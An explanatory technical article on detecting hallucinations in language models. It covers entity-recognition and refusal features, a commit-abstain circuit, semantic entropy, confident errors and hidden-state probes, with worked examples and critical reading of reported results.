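Whether such a signal can warn of a hallucination depends on what it reflects. Recognizing the name in a question, knowing the requested fact and deciding to answer are separate. A model may recognize a researcher's name, fail to recall any of his papers, and give a title anyway. A signal that reflects only recognition would then wrongly suggest that the answer is reliable.

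In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found that the model declines to answer by default and that familiar names suppress this default.

### Features and attribution graphs

Single neurons, the smallest units in a layer, are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore work with features, which are patterns of internal activity that often match one recognizable concept. Their method has six steps:

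1. **Train a stand-in.** Each layer of the model contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLPs. It has 30 million features, and training favors solutions in which only a few are active at once.
2. **Label the features.** They look at the texts that activate a feature and name it accordingly, for example "Texas".
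3. **Run a prompt through the stand-in.** They copy the attention patterns from the real model and add "error nodes" for whatever the stand-in fails to reproduce.
4. **Compute the direct effects.** For each active feature, they calculate how much it raises or lowers every later feature and the candidate output token. The result is an attribution graph, with features as nodes and effects as the links between them.
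5. **Simplify the graph.** They remove weak nodes and links, and group related features by hand.
6. **Test the graph on the real model.** They suppress or boost a group of features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph for this prompt includes a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with California features, the model wrote "Sacramento".

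A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, develops the method on an 18-layer model. Outside researchers can't apply the method to Claude because its weights are private, but the free software library *circuit-tracer* carries out the same steps on open models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that the library supports models including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

### An unknown name, a known name and a familiar name

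Michael Batkin is an invented name. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked in the chat format which sport he plays, it apologized and said it could find no record of him.

In the graph for the apology, features that are active in any chat prompt directly activate a group of "can't answer" features, which promote the apology. Features for unfamiliar names further activate this group. Other features, activated by the word "sport", promote naming a sport, but they are too weak to override the apology. The researchers attribute the habit of declining to post-training, since a base model continues the text with something plausible.

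Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to him, which activate a group of "known answer" features. Both groups suppress the "can't answer" features, which are 10% as active as in the Batkin prompt, and the model answers "Basketball".

The third case is a real hallucination. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Karpathy's name weakly activated several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt, while Batson's activated none. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model recognized Karpathy's name and that this suppressed its default of declining, even though it did not have the answer.

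The Karpathy example looks more like knowledge overshadowing than a missing fact. In one of the paper's transcripts, the reply goes on to attribute the ImageNet paper mainly to others, then names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. The model therefore seems to have had a correct answer but produced a more famous paper first.

### Switching the model between declining and inventing

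The researchers tested the graphs by changing one group of features at a time and recording the most probable start of the reply. They expressed the strength of each change as a multiple of the group's normal activity, so a negative strength pushes that activity below zero.

| Question about | Group changed | Strength | Most probable start of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | | A refusal (99.7%) |
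| Batkin | "Can't answer" | −10 | "Chess" (39%) |
| Batkin | "Known answer" | +5 | "Chess" (51%) |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" | −20 | "Chess" (88%) |
| Jordan | None | | "Basketball" (99.9%) |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" | +20 | A refusal (54%) |
| Jordan | "Known answer" | −20 | Words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" | +20 | "Basketball" (99%) |

Boosting the "known answer" group had a similar effect on the question about Batson. At 5 times normal activity, the model wrote that he had published several papers but that it could not confidently cite one. At 15 times, it called him an American author and invented a book about business ethics, *The Batson Principle*. Strongly suppressing the same group in the Karpathy prompt made the model apologize and ask for more context.

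These experiments are good evidence that the features help cause the model to answer or decline. However, Lindsey and colleagues note that the changes had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity. The result in the last row of the table also contradicts the graph, according to which boosting the "unknown name" group should lead to a refusal. They conclude that the circuit is only part of the mechanism.

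### Limits of the method

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. They make no claim about how common each mechanism is. The study therefore can't show what share of hallucinations occur because a familiar name switches off the default.

Several of the limits they list matter especially for hallucinations:

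- The stand-in is less likely to have features for obscure people and topics. Error nodes, which nobody can interpret, then dominate the graph.
- The graphs show active features, so they are poor at explaining why a model did *not* decline. The researchers found this circuit by comparing two nearly identical prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name.
- The method copies the attention patterns without explaining them, although a fact may reach the answer through attention.
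- Each graph covers a single output token, and prompts can be at most about 100 tokens long. Interpreting one graph can take a researcher more than an hour.

This method can currently be used to study individual answers, but not to detect hallucinations as a chatbot runs. The paper gives no error rate or false alarm rate for predicting hallucinations from the "known answer" features.

### Entity-recognition features in Gemma and Llama

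The idea that models have features for familiar names came from an earlier study with far more examples, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues examined the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's family of open models, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

They extracted features with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a hidden state instead of an MLP's output. A sparse autoencoder represents a hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

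$$\mathbf{x}\approx\mathbf{b}+\sum_j a_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the direction for feature $j$, $a_j$ is how active that feature is, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training penalizes the error in rebuilding $\mathbf{x}$ and the number of active features. Researchers can boost a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the hidden state, which they call steering.

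Ferrando and colleagues collected about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked the models for facts about each, such as a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest. They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name.

A feature's score is the difference between how often it is active for known and unknown entities. If a feature is active for 80% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones, its score for unknown entities is 0.7. To find features that work for any kind of entity, the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top "unknown" feature was active for the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and for "Turquoise Submarine" as a Beatles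 song, while the top "known" feature was active for the real names.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features also affected the chat model. The researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Boosting the "unknown" feature made it decline almost all of them. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, and boosting the "known" feature reduced them slightly. The model declined a question about an invented player, Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when the researchers boosted the "known" feature. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

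The "unknown" feature also seems to interfere with recall. Certain attention heads retrieve facts about a name from its last token, and they attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Boosting the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even when the name was known. A model might therefore decline to answer partly because the feature blocks access to facts the model has.

When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma was biased toward "yes" even for unknown ones. The internal feature therefore separated known from unknown names better than the model's own answers did.

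### The commit-abstain circuit

A model should also decline when a question has no answer, however familiar the names in it are. In September 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components behind that choice in ten instruction-tuned models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of three sets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions:

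- KUQ has open questions, including some about unsolved problems and future events.
- SQuAD 2.0 asks about a passage, which may not contain the answer.
- MuSiQue requires combining facts from several documents, one of which may be missing.

Nguyen and colleagues treat any substantive answer to an unanswerable question as a hallucination. This definition includes answers that are not confident falsehoods, as their two case studies show. In one, a passage says that many of the Scottish Labour party's key figures were not returned to parliament, and the question asks whose key figures did return. The model replied that Labour's did not, which is true and corrects the question. In the other, a model agreed that data sharing can improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis, which is reasonable.

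**Measuring the choice.** Before turning its output into probabilities, a model gives every token a score, called a logit. The researchers listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Cannot", and counted every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin compares the highest logit in each group:

$$\Delta(x)=z_{\text{answer}}(x)-z_{\text{abstain}}(x)$$

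If the top answer token has a logit of 14 and the top abstention token has a logit of 12.5, the margin is 1.5, which predicts that the model will answer. The sign of the margin, measured before the model generated its first token, correctly predicted whether it would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

The margin also helped distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.811. The models still answered 27% of the unanswerable questions, but by the same measure they declined about 29% of the answerable ones, so their errors were not mainly due to overconfidence.

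**Finding the components.** The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from every attention head and MLP. To find the ones that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each of the 72 to 87 most promising components in a model an adjustable gate, from 0 (removed) to 1 (normal):

1. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. They added pressure to open every gate. Components whose gates stayed shut are called abstention-promoting.
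3. They returned to the gates from step 1 and added pressure to close them all. Components whose gates stayed open are called commitment-promoting.

Each circuit had 16 to 64 components, and the median circuit made up 5.2% of the model's heads and MLPs. In all ten models, the commitment-promoting components were concentrated in earlier layers. The researchers propose that a push toward answering builds up early, and that a later push toward declining is often too weak to reverse it.

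The names of the two types are misleading because they depend on how a component's contribution *differs* between answerable and unanswerable questions. The first row below is invented and the second comes from the paper.

| Contribution when answerable | Contribution when unanswerable | Difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | +2.0 | Commitment-promoting |
| +0.3 | +1.5 | −1.2 | Abstention-promoting |

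The component in the first row is classified as commitment-promoting, even though it pushes toward declining only when the question has no answer, as a good abstention signal should. The component in the second row always pushes toward answering.

Removing the commitment-promoting components switched 31.7% of all decisions from declining to answering, and only 3.4% the other way. It also lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 when the same number of random components were removed. Nguyen and colleagues call the result counterintuitive, but the labels help explain it, since it makes sense if many of these components detect unanswerable questions.

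Removing the abstention-promoting components switched 17.1% of decisions to answering and 7.8% to declining. Llama 3B and Phi-4 mini account for this imbalance. In the other eight models, an average of 9.2% of decisions switched to answering and 9.5% to declining, and in four models more decisions switched to declining than to answering. The evidence that these components hold models back from answering is inconsistent.

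Boosting gave clearer results. Tripling the output of the abstention-promoting components made the models answer fewer unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but also decline more answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). Tripling the output of the commitment-promoting components had the opposite effect, with the models answering 41.8% of unanswerable questions and declining 21.0% of answerable ones. Boosting either type changed how often the models answered without making them better at answering only the answerable questions.

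The researchers also boosted the components by a factor of up to 1,000. Boosting the commitment-promoting components almost eliminated abstentions, but boosting the abstention-promoting ones did not eliminate answers. The researchers interpret this as showing that the push toward declining is inherently weaker. But a component boosted this much overwhelms the rest of the computation, and even a nonsensical reply counts as an answer unless it begins with one of the 17 tokens.

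For each model, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell answerable from unanswerable questions using the contributions of the circuit's components. The network reached 81.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 69.2% and 0.782 for the margin alone. The strongest competing method, a trained probe, had an average AUROC of 0.838.

The paper emphasizes that the network declined far fewer answerable questions, but how often it allowed answers to unanswerable ones is more relevant to hallucination. The figures below are derived from the paper's accuracy and recall, averaged over the ten models.

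| Question set | Unanswerable but answered, margin | Same, network | Answerable but declined, margin | Same, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% | 8% | 24% | 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% | 39% | 25% | 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% | 26% | 47% | 19% |

The network prevented most unsupported answers on KUQ and hardly any on SQuAD 2.0, but more than doubled their number on MuSiQue. A stricter threshold would reduce unsupported answers but also increase refusals of answerable questions.

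The researchers located a new circuit in each model, so only the procedure transfers between models. They repeated the procedure successfully on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The trained networks also worked on two new question sets without retraining. Across 12 models, they were more accurate than the margin in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 6.9 points. However, the new sets resemble the old ones. One has unanswerable questions like KUQ's, and the other requires combining several documents, as MuSiQue does. None of the experiments covered wrong answers to answerable questions, a category that includes the Afonso error and most others discussed so far.

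### Which signals could warn of an error

All the signals in these studies are available before the first answer token, but they measure different things.

| Signal | What it mainly reflects | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| "Known" and "unknown" entity features (Ferrando and colleagues) | Recognizing the name | At the last token of the name |
| "Known answer" features (Lindsey and colleagues) | Recognizing the name or topic | Before the answer |
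| "Can't answer" features (Lindsey and colleagues) | Deciding to decline | Before the answer |
| Commit-abstain margin (Nguyen and colleagues) | Deciding to answer | Before the answer |
| Network trained on the circuit (Nguyen and colleagues) | Whether the question can be answered at all | Before the answer |

None of these shows whether the model knows the requested fact. A model that recognizes King Afonso II could have an active "known" feature and a high margin whether it is about to name the right mother or the wrong one. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a case in which Gemma, prompted in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering the entity features still worked as usual.

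In a separate experiment, Ferrando and colleagues came closer to measuring knowledge of the fact itself. They used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B, an older model, and excluded questions it declined to answer. They looked for features whose activity at the last token before the answer differed between correct and incorrect answers. The feature that best separated the two was also active in ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

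This single feature predicted errors on questions about films, cities and songs with an AUROC of 0.732, which is well above chance but far from reliable. The researchers did not report a false alarm rate or check whether the wrong answers expressed doubt.

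## Measuring disagreement among repeated answers

Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question ten times and see whether the answers agree, whereas reading a model's features requires access to its internals. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, made this kind of check prominent. Its measure, semantic entropy, is low when repeated answers mean the same thing and high when their meanings differ. Three of the four researchers had introduced the measure in 2023.

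The measure targets confabulations, which the paper defines as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer changes with details that shouldn't matter, such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model correctly answered KRAS G12C on some runs and incorrectly answered KRAS G12D on others. The definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training text.

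Kim and colleagues give "confabulation" a conflicting definition. They count an error as a confabulation only if the model never gives the right answer or admits doubt, however the question is reworded and whatever the instructions or sampling settings. The sotorasib error doesn't qualify because the model sometimes answers correctly. An invented birthday that changes on every run and is never correct could qualify under both definitions.

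### From ten answers to one number

The method has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1, a setting that leaves its token probabilities unsharpened. It also answers once at a temperature of 0.1, which strongly favors the most probable tokens. The researchers grade this last answer as the model's real one.
2. **Group by meaning.** Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true too. Another language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, makes this judgment. It sees the question as well, because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to a question about France's capital.
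3. **Find each group's probability.** The method adds up the probabilities of the answers in a group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. **Compute the entropy** of these group probabilities:

$$\mathrm{SE}=-\sum_{c}p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Here $c$ is a group and $p(c)$ its probability. If the token probabilities are unavailable, a "discrete" version uses the share of answers in each group as $p(c)$, and it performed about as well.

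Suppose a model answers the question about Afonso II's mother ten times. Six answers name Dulce, three name Urraca and one names somebody else. The discrete version gives

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.31+0.36+0.23=0.90$$

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. Other splits give these values:

| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
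| All the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 0.90 |
| All different | 2.30 |

Ten identical answers score 0 whether they all name Dulce or all name Urraca. Each question also gets a single score, so the 6, 3 and 1 split scores 0.90 whichever name the user sees. That score can show that the model is unsure, but not whether the name on the screen is wrong.

### Why grouping by meaning helps

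Suppose all ten answers name Dulce, each in different words. A measure that treats every string as a separate answer gives 2.30 nats, the highest possible value for ten answers. Grouping the answers by meaning reduces this to 0. The paper gives a real example from Llama 2 70B, which kept answering "industrial" in different sentences when asked which sector of construction covers refineries and power plants. Entropy over strings flagged the answer as a likely confabulation, but semantic entropy did not.

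In case A of the earlier table of invented probabilities, two of the three answers are phrasings of the true one, so the entropy falls from 1.09 nats over strings to 0.67 over meanings. In case B, where the false answer "Urraca" had a probability of 0.90, semantic entropy is only 0.33 nats, so the confident falsehood counts as safer than case A by this measure.

Grouping can also go wrong. When the researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

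### The original results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. They used 400 test questions from each of five sets, covering trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), real Google searches (NQ-Open), life sciences (BioASQ) and elementary arithmetic (SVAMP). They withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions because the models made too few errors to study when given the passages.

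Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the scores were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, after showing it the sampled alternatives | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| A probe trained on the final hidden state | 0.687 |

An AUROC of 0.790 means that in about one comparison in five, a wrong answer looked more certain than a right one. The score for semantic entropy varied little between model families, from 0.78 to 0.81. The method also needed no answers marked right or wrong, unlike the probe, which did worse on question sets it had not been trained on. Asking the model seemed to work better in larger models, so its disadvantage may be smaller in more capable ones.

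These scores cover every wrong answer, including the consistent errors that the method isn't designed to catch. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard them as a lower bound on how well it detects arbitrary errors. They also infer that arbitrary errors were a main category, because a probe that can in principle detect other kinds too scored lower. That inference depends on how good the probe was, and later probes have done better.

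Repeated long answers are harder to compare, because they may mention different facts without disagreeing. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers had a language model extract each factual claim and write six questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average semantic entropy over the six questions. This worked better than two ways of asking GPT-4 about its own claims. The test covered only 150 claims about 21 people, and 45 of the claims were false.

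### Results on newer models

On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, van Dijk reports an AUROC of 0.70 for semantic entropy with Mistral 7B, compared with 0.78 for a probe that reads attention patterns in a single pass. The comparison isn't entirely fair to semantic entropy, because its score comes from another team's paper and van Dijk trained the probe on HotpotQA questions, while semantic entropy needs no training.

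Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy fell along chains of false claims, and it was low from the start. In the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, it averaged 0.255 nats for the first false claim in a chain and 0.167 for those that followed directly. If one answer in ten differs from the other nine, semantic entropy is 0.33 nats, so many of these claims must have produced little or no disagreement. The study gives no matching figures for true claims, so these averages do not show how well a threshold would separate true claims from false ones.

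Another problem is that some errors have a cause that acts the same way on every run. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, examines errors caused by spurious correlations, such as a link in the training data between a surname and a nationality. It finds that models make these errors confidently, that larger models make them too, and that current detection methods miss them. The errors persist even after training that teaches a model to refuse. Like knowledge overshadowing, such a correlation would push each new answer toward the same mistake.

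None of these studies measured semantic entropy on the leading models of 2026. The discrete version could be run on them because it needs only text, but its accuracy on them is unknown.

### Errors made with certainty

A model may be consistently wrong even when it can produce the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues looked for cases where a model makes such errors with high certainty. They call these errors CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence".

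The researchers took questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, and had each model answer every question six times, once by greedy decoding and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a model as knowing the answer only if all six replies matched it exactly. *HACK*, a later paper by the team, used the same test. Simhi and colleagues report that models usually got all six right or all six wrong, with fewer than 6% of questions in between. A mixture of right and wrong answers, as in the sotorasib example, was therefore uncommon at this temperature, though six wrong answers may still differ from one another.

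The researchers then asked the known questions again after a short introduction. One was the child's request for help with a school project. The other, with deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test and for whom guessing is better than leaving a blank. Only the second invites careless answers. If the greedy answer was now wrong, they counted it as an error despite knowledge. They discarded 10% to 45% of the apparent cases to avoid counting synonyms and near matches as errors.

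The study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy over ten answers sampled at temperature 1. For each measure, the researchers used a sample with equal numbers of wrong and correct answers and chose the threshold that minimized the number of wrong answers labeled certain plus the number of correct answers labeled uncertain. This choice works against their hypothesis because it labels as few wrong answers certain as it can without labeling too many correct answers uncertain.

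The paper's printed formula for semantic entropy averages $-\ln p(c)$ over the groups of answers with equal weight, whereas Farquhar and colleagues weight each group by its probability. With equal weights, ten answers split 9 to 1 score 1.20 nats and ten split evenly score 0.69, so nine matching answers would look *less* certain than five. If the team computed its semantic entropy figures with the printed formula, it would have classified some nearly unanimous errors as uncertain.

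Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the certainty threshold, depending on the model, question set and measure. *HACK* used 56 everyday prompts in place of the two introductions and found a similar range, 9% to 43%. Measured by semantic entropy alone, the share of certain errors in Mistral 7B rose after post-training, from 11.2% in the base version to 22.8% in the instruction-tuned version on TriviaQA, and from 20.0% to 31.2% on Natural Questions. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model made its errors with about the same certainty as the 9-billion version, or slightly more.

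These percentages are shares of errors, and the errors were uncommon. With the child's introduction, the base version of Mistral made 691 errors on about 19,600 TriviaQA questions it could answer. About a fifth of those errors were certain by first-token probability, which is 0.7% of the questions. That figure excludes confident errors on questions where the model doesn't know the answer, which the study didn't examine.

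The paper prints one example from each of six models, all with the child's introduction:

| Question (shortened) | Answer when asked directly | Answer after the introduction | First-token probability | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas given off by concentrated hydrochloric acid | Hydrogen chloride | Hydrogen gas | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban* | Scholastic Inc | J.K. Rowling | 0.99 | 0.00 |
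| Writer of the song "The Climb" | Alexander | Miley Cyrus | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Term for random genetic change in a small population | Genetic drift | Mutation | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Actor who played the mother in *Lost in Space* | June Lockhart | Molly Parker | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Measure of the number of species in an area | Biodiversity | Species richness | 0.31 | 0.00 |

The first three show why repeated sampling fails here. The model can give the right answer, but with this prompt it keeps giving the same wrong one. Rowling and Cyrus are the most famous names connected with the book and the song, which fits the overshadowing explanation, though the study didn't test it.

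The last two may not be errors. Molly Parker played the mother in the 2018 remake of *Lost in Space*, and "species richness" is the standard term for the number of species in an area. In both cases, the question set lists only one of the acceptable answers. Such cases inflate the count of confident errors, but it is hard to say by how much. *HACK* checked 40 random responses that its exact-match test had marked wrong and found only one that was essentially right.

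Errors made with certainty also recurred across the two introductions too often to be random noise. Their overlap, the number that occurred with both introductions divided by the number that occurred with either, was 7% to 27% when certainty was measured by semantic entropy. Random samples of the same number of errors overlapped by 3% to 11%.

### Which safeguards missed these errors

A system can abstain whenever a certainty score is too low. Simhi and colleagues tried this with three scores: first-token probability, the average improbability of the sampled answers (predictive entropy), and the share of sampled answers that differ in wording. All three missed a substantial share of the errors, and the last performed worst. Some misses are true by definition, since a method that detects uncertainty can't catch an error the model makes with certainty. A stricter threshold would block more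 errors but also withhold more correct answers.

*HACK* measured what share of high-certainty errors each type of safeguard stopped. Prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer or otherwise pushed it toward truthfulness stopped the smallest share. Methods that used certainty scores were second worst, although they did well on hallucinations in general. Probes on hidden states had the smallest drop in performance when the test moved from all errors to high-certainty ones. In the published version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues add a probe that they report outperforms existing methods on these errors.

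Rewording the question might expose some errors that resampling misses. Of the errors that occurred with at least one of the two introductions, only 30% to 50% occurred with both, so in many cases a different introduction would have changed the answer. Farquhar and colleagues suggest varying the question in this way as a form of cross-examination. Kim and colleagues found that about ten rewordings are usually enough to show whether a model can produce the right answer. But a detector that flags any disagreement between wordings would also raise a false alarm whenever the user saw the right answer and another wording produced a wrong one.

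### Cost and timing

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy as more complex to calculate than token-level entropy, because it always requires several answers. In the standard setup, the model writes ten answers in addition to the one it gives the user. To sort the ten into groups, the method compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions, which takes 18 entailment checks if all ten agree and up to 90 if they all differ. A small specialized model can run these checks with little compute, but the full model still has to write the ten answers.

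Checking a longer text takes much more computation. In the biography test, each claim required 18 new answers and the average biography contained about seven claims, so checking a one-paragraph biography took nearly 130 short answers, plus the model calls that extracted the claims and wrote the questions.

Using fewer samples saves money but makes it more likely that disagreement will be missed. In case B, each run has a 10% chance of naming Dulce. If the model is run ten times, there is a 35% chance that every run returns "Urraca", which gives an entropy of 0. With three runs, the chance is 73%.

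The warning usually comes late because the method compares meanings, and an answer's meaning may not be clear until it is complete. "The mother of Afonso II was" could be the start of either answer. The software can run the ten samples in parallel and hold back its reply until it has compared them, so a user could see the warning before the answer. But by then the model has already written ten complete answers, any of which may contain the error. The delay is longer for a biography because checking can start only once there are claims to check. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Kossen and colleagues with a variant that uses less computation by training probes to estimate semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single pass.

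## Reading warnings from a model's internal activity as it writes

Semantic entropy needs ten extra answers because it uses only the text that a model produces. A probe can work from a single answer because it uses the hidden states, which are numbers that the model computes anyway. It therefore adds almost no computation, and it can score each word before the model finishes the sentence.

### From labeled examples to a score

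The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, $\mathbf{w}$ the list of weights and $b$ the constant. Suppose that a hidden state had only two numbers instead of thousands, and that researchers had recorded it at four names in a model's answers, two of them false and two true. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them in small steps, so that the false names score higher and the true ones lower. If it ends with $\mathbf{w}=(2,-1)$ and $b=-1$, the scores are:

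| Hidden state | Label | $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | False | 2 | 0.88 |
| (3, 1) | False | 4 | 0.98 |
| (1, 2) | True | −1 | 0.27 |
| (0, 2) | True | −3 | 0.05 |
| (1.5, 1) | New name, no label | 1 | 0.73 |

For the first name, the total is $2\times2-1\times1-1=2$, and $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88. The new name's score of 0.73 would trigger a warning at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

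Training only adjusts the probe's weights to separate the training examples. If most of the false names in those examples came from medical answers, the probe might learn to detect medical text rather than false names, and its scores would be of little use for questions about history.

### Before, during and after the answer

A probe can use the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything. It can also score each token of the answer as it appears, or only the last one. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared probes at these points in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They counted any error as a hallucination, including failures of reasoning. The table shows the AUROC of separate probes for two of the models.

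| Model and task | End of question | Answer token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

Probes did best at the answer token, which is the last token of the words that determine whether the reply is right, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The researchers used a language model to find this token once the reply was complete. A live monitor can't do this because it must score tokens before it knows which of them will matter.

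The probe in the first column gives its warning before the model starts to answer, and it performs well above chance. But it gives only one score per question. If a model answers Dulce on one run and Urraca on another, the hidden state at the end of the question is the same both times, so the right answer and the wrong one get the same score.

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on one of ten datasets worked on the other nine. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but few were higher than those from the model's output scores alone. The measure was also generous, because it counted a probe that ranked answers in the wrong order as a success. Transfer was better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers concluded that models have a separate signal of correctness for each kind of skill, and advised caution in deploying trained detectors.

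### Predicting disagreement from a single answer

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried to improve transfer by changing the label. Instead of training a probe to predict whether an answer was right, they trained it to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree:

1. The model answers a question once by greedy decoding, and the researchers save a hidden state from the end of the question or the end of the answer.
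2. The model answers ten more times at temperature 1, and the researchers compute the semantic entropy.
3. They split all the questions into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group, choosing the threshold that keeps the values within each group as close together as possible.
4. A linear probe learns to predict the group from the saved hidden state.

The ten extra answers are needed only during training, and nobody has to know the right answers. The probes predicted the group with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and question set. They did only slightly worse when reading the model's internal activity at the end of the question than at the end of the answer.

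One experiment tested whether the probe tracked the model's uncertainty and not just the type of question. When the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer, its accuracy on trivia rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores fell too, although its training data had included no such passages. On the biomedical questions, however, some of the probe's success probably came from recognizing the question format, because many were yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for the model's answers to differ.

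These probes predicted wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when both were tested on familiar question sets, and did better by 2 to 11 AUROC points on unfamiliar ones. They did not match full semantic entropy. Like semantic entropy, they miss errors that a model repeats on every run, because the training label for such questions is "low entropy".

### Marking false names and dates in long answers

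Both studies used answers of about a sentence. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied answers of several paragraphs, which mix true and false details. They trained probes to score every token. They chose to check entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has a clear first and last token, while a claim can be spread over a whole sentence.

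To get labels, the researchers had each model write long answers to thousands of prompts about specialist topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the entities in each answer and used web search to label each one as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinations and gave every token the label of its entity. The instructions required an entity to be correct in its sentence, so naming a real queen as the wrong king's mother would count as an error. The instructions did not cover whether the answer had expressed doubt.

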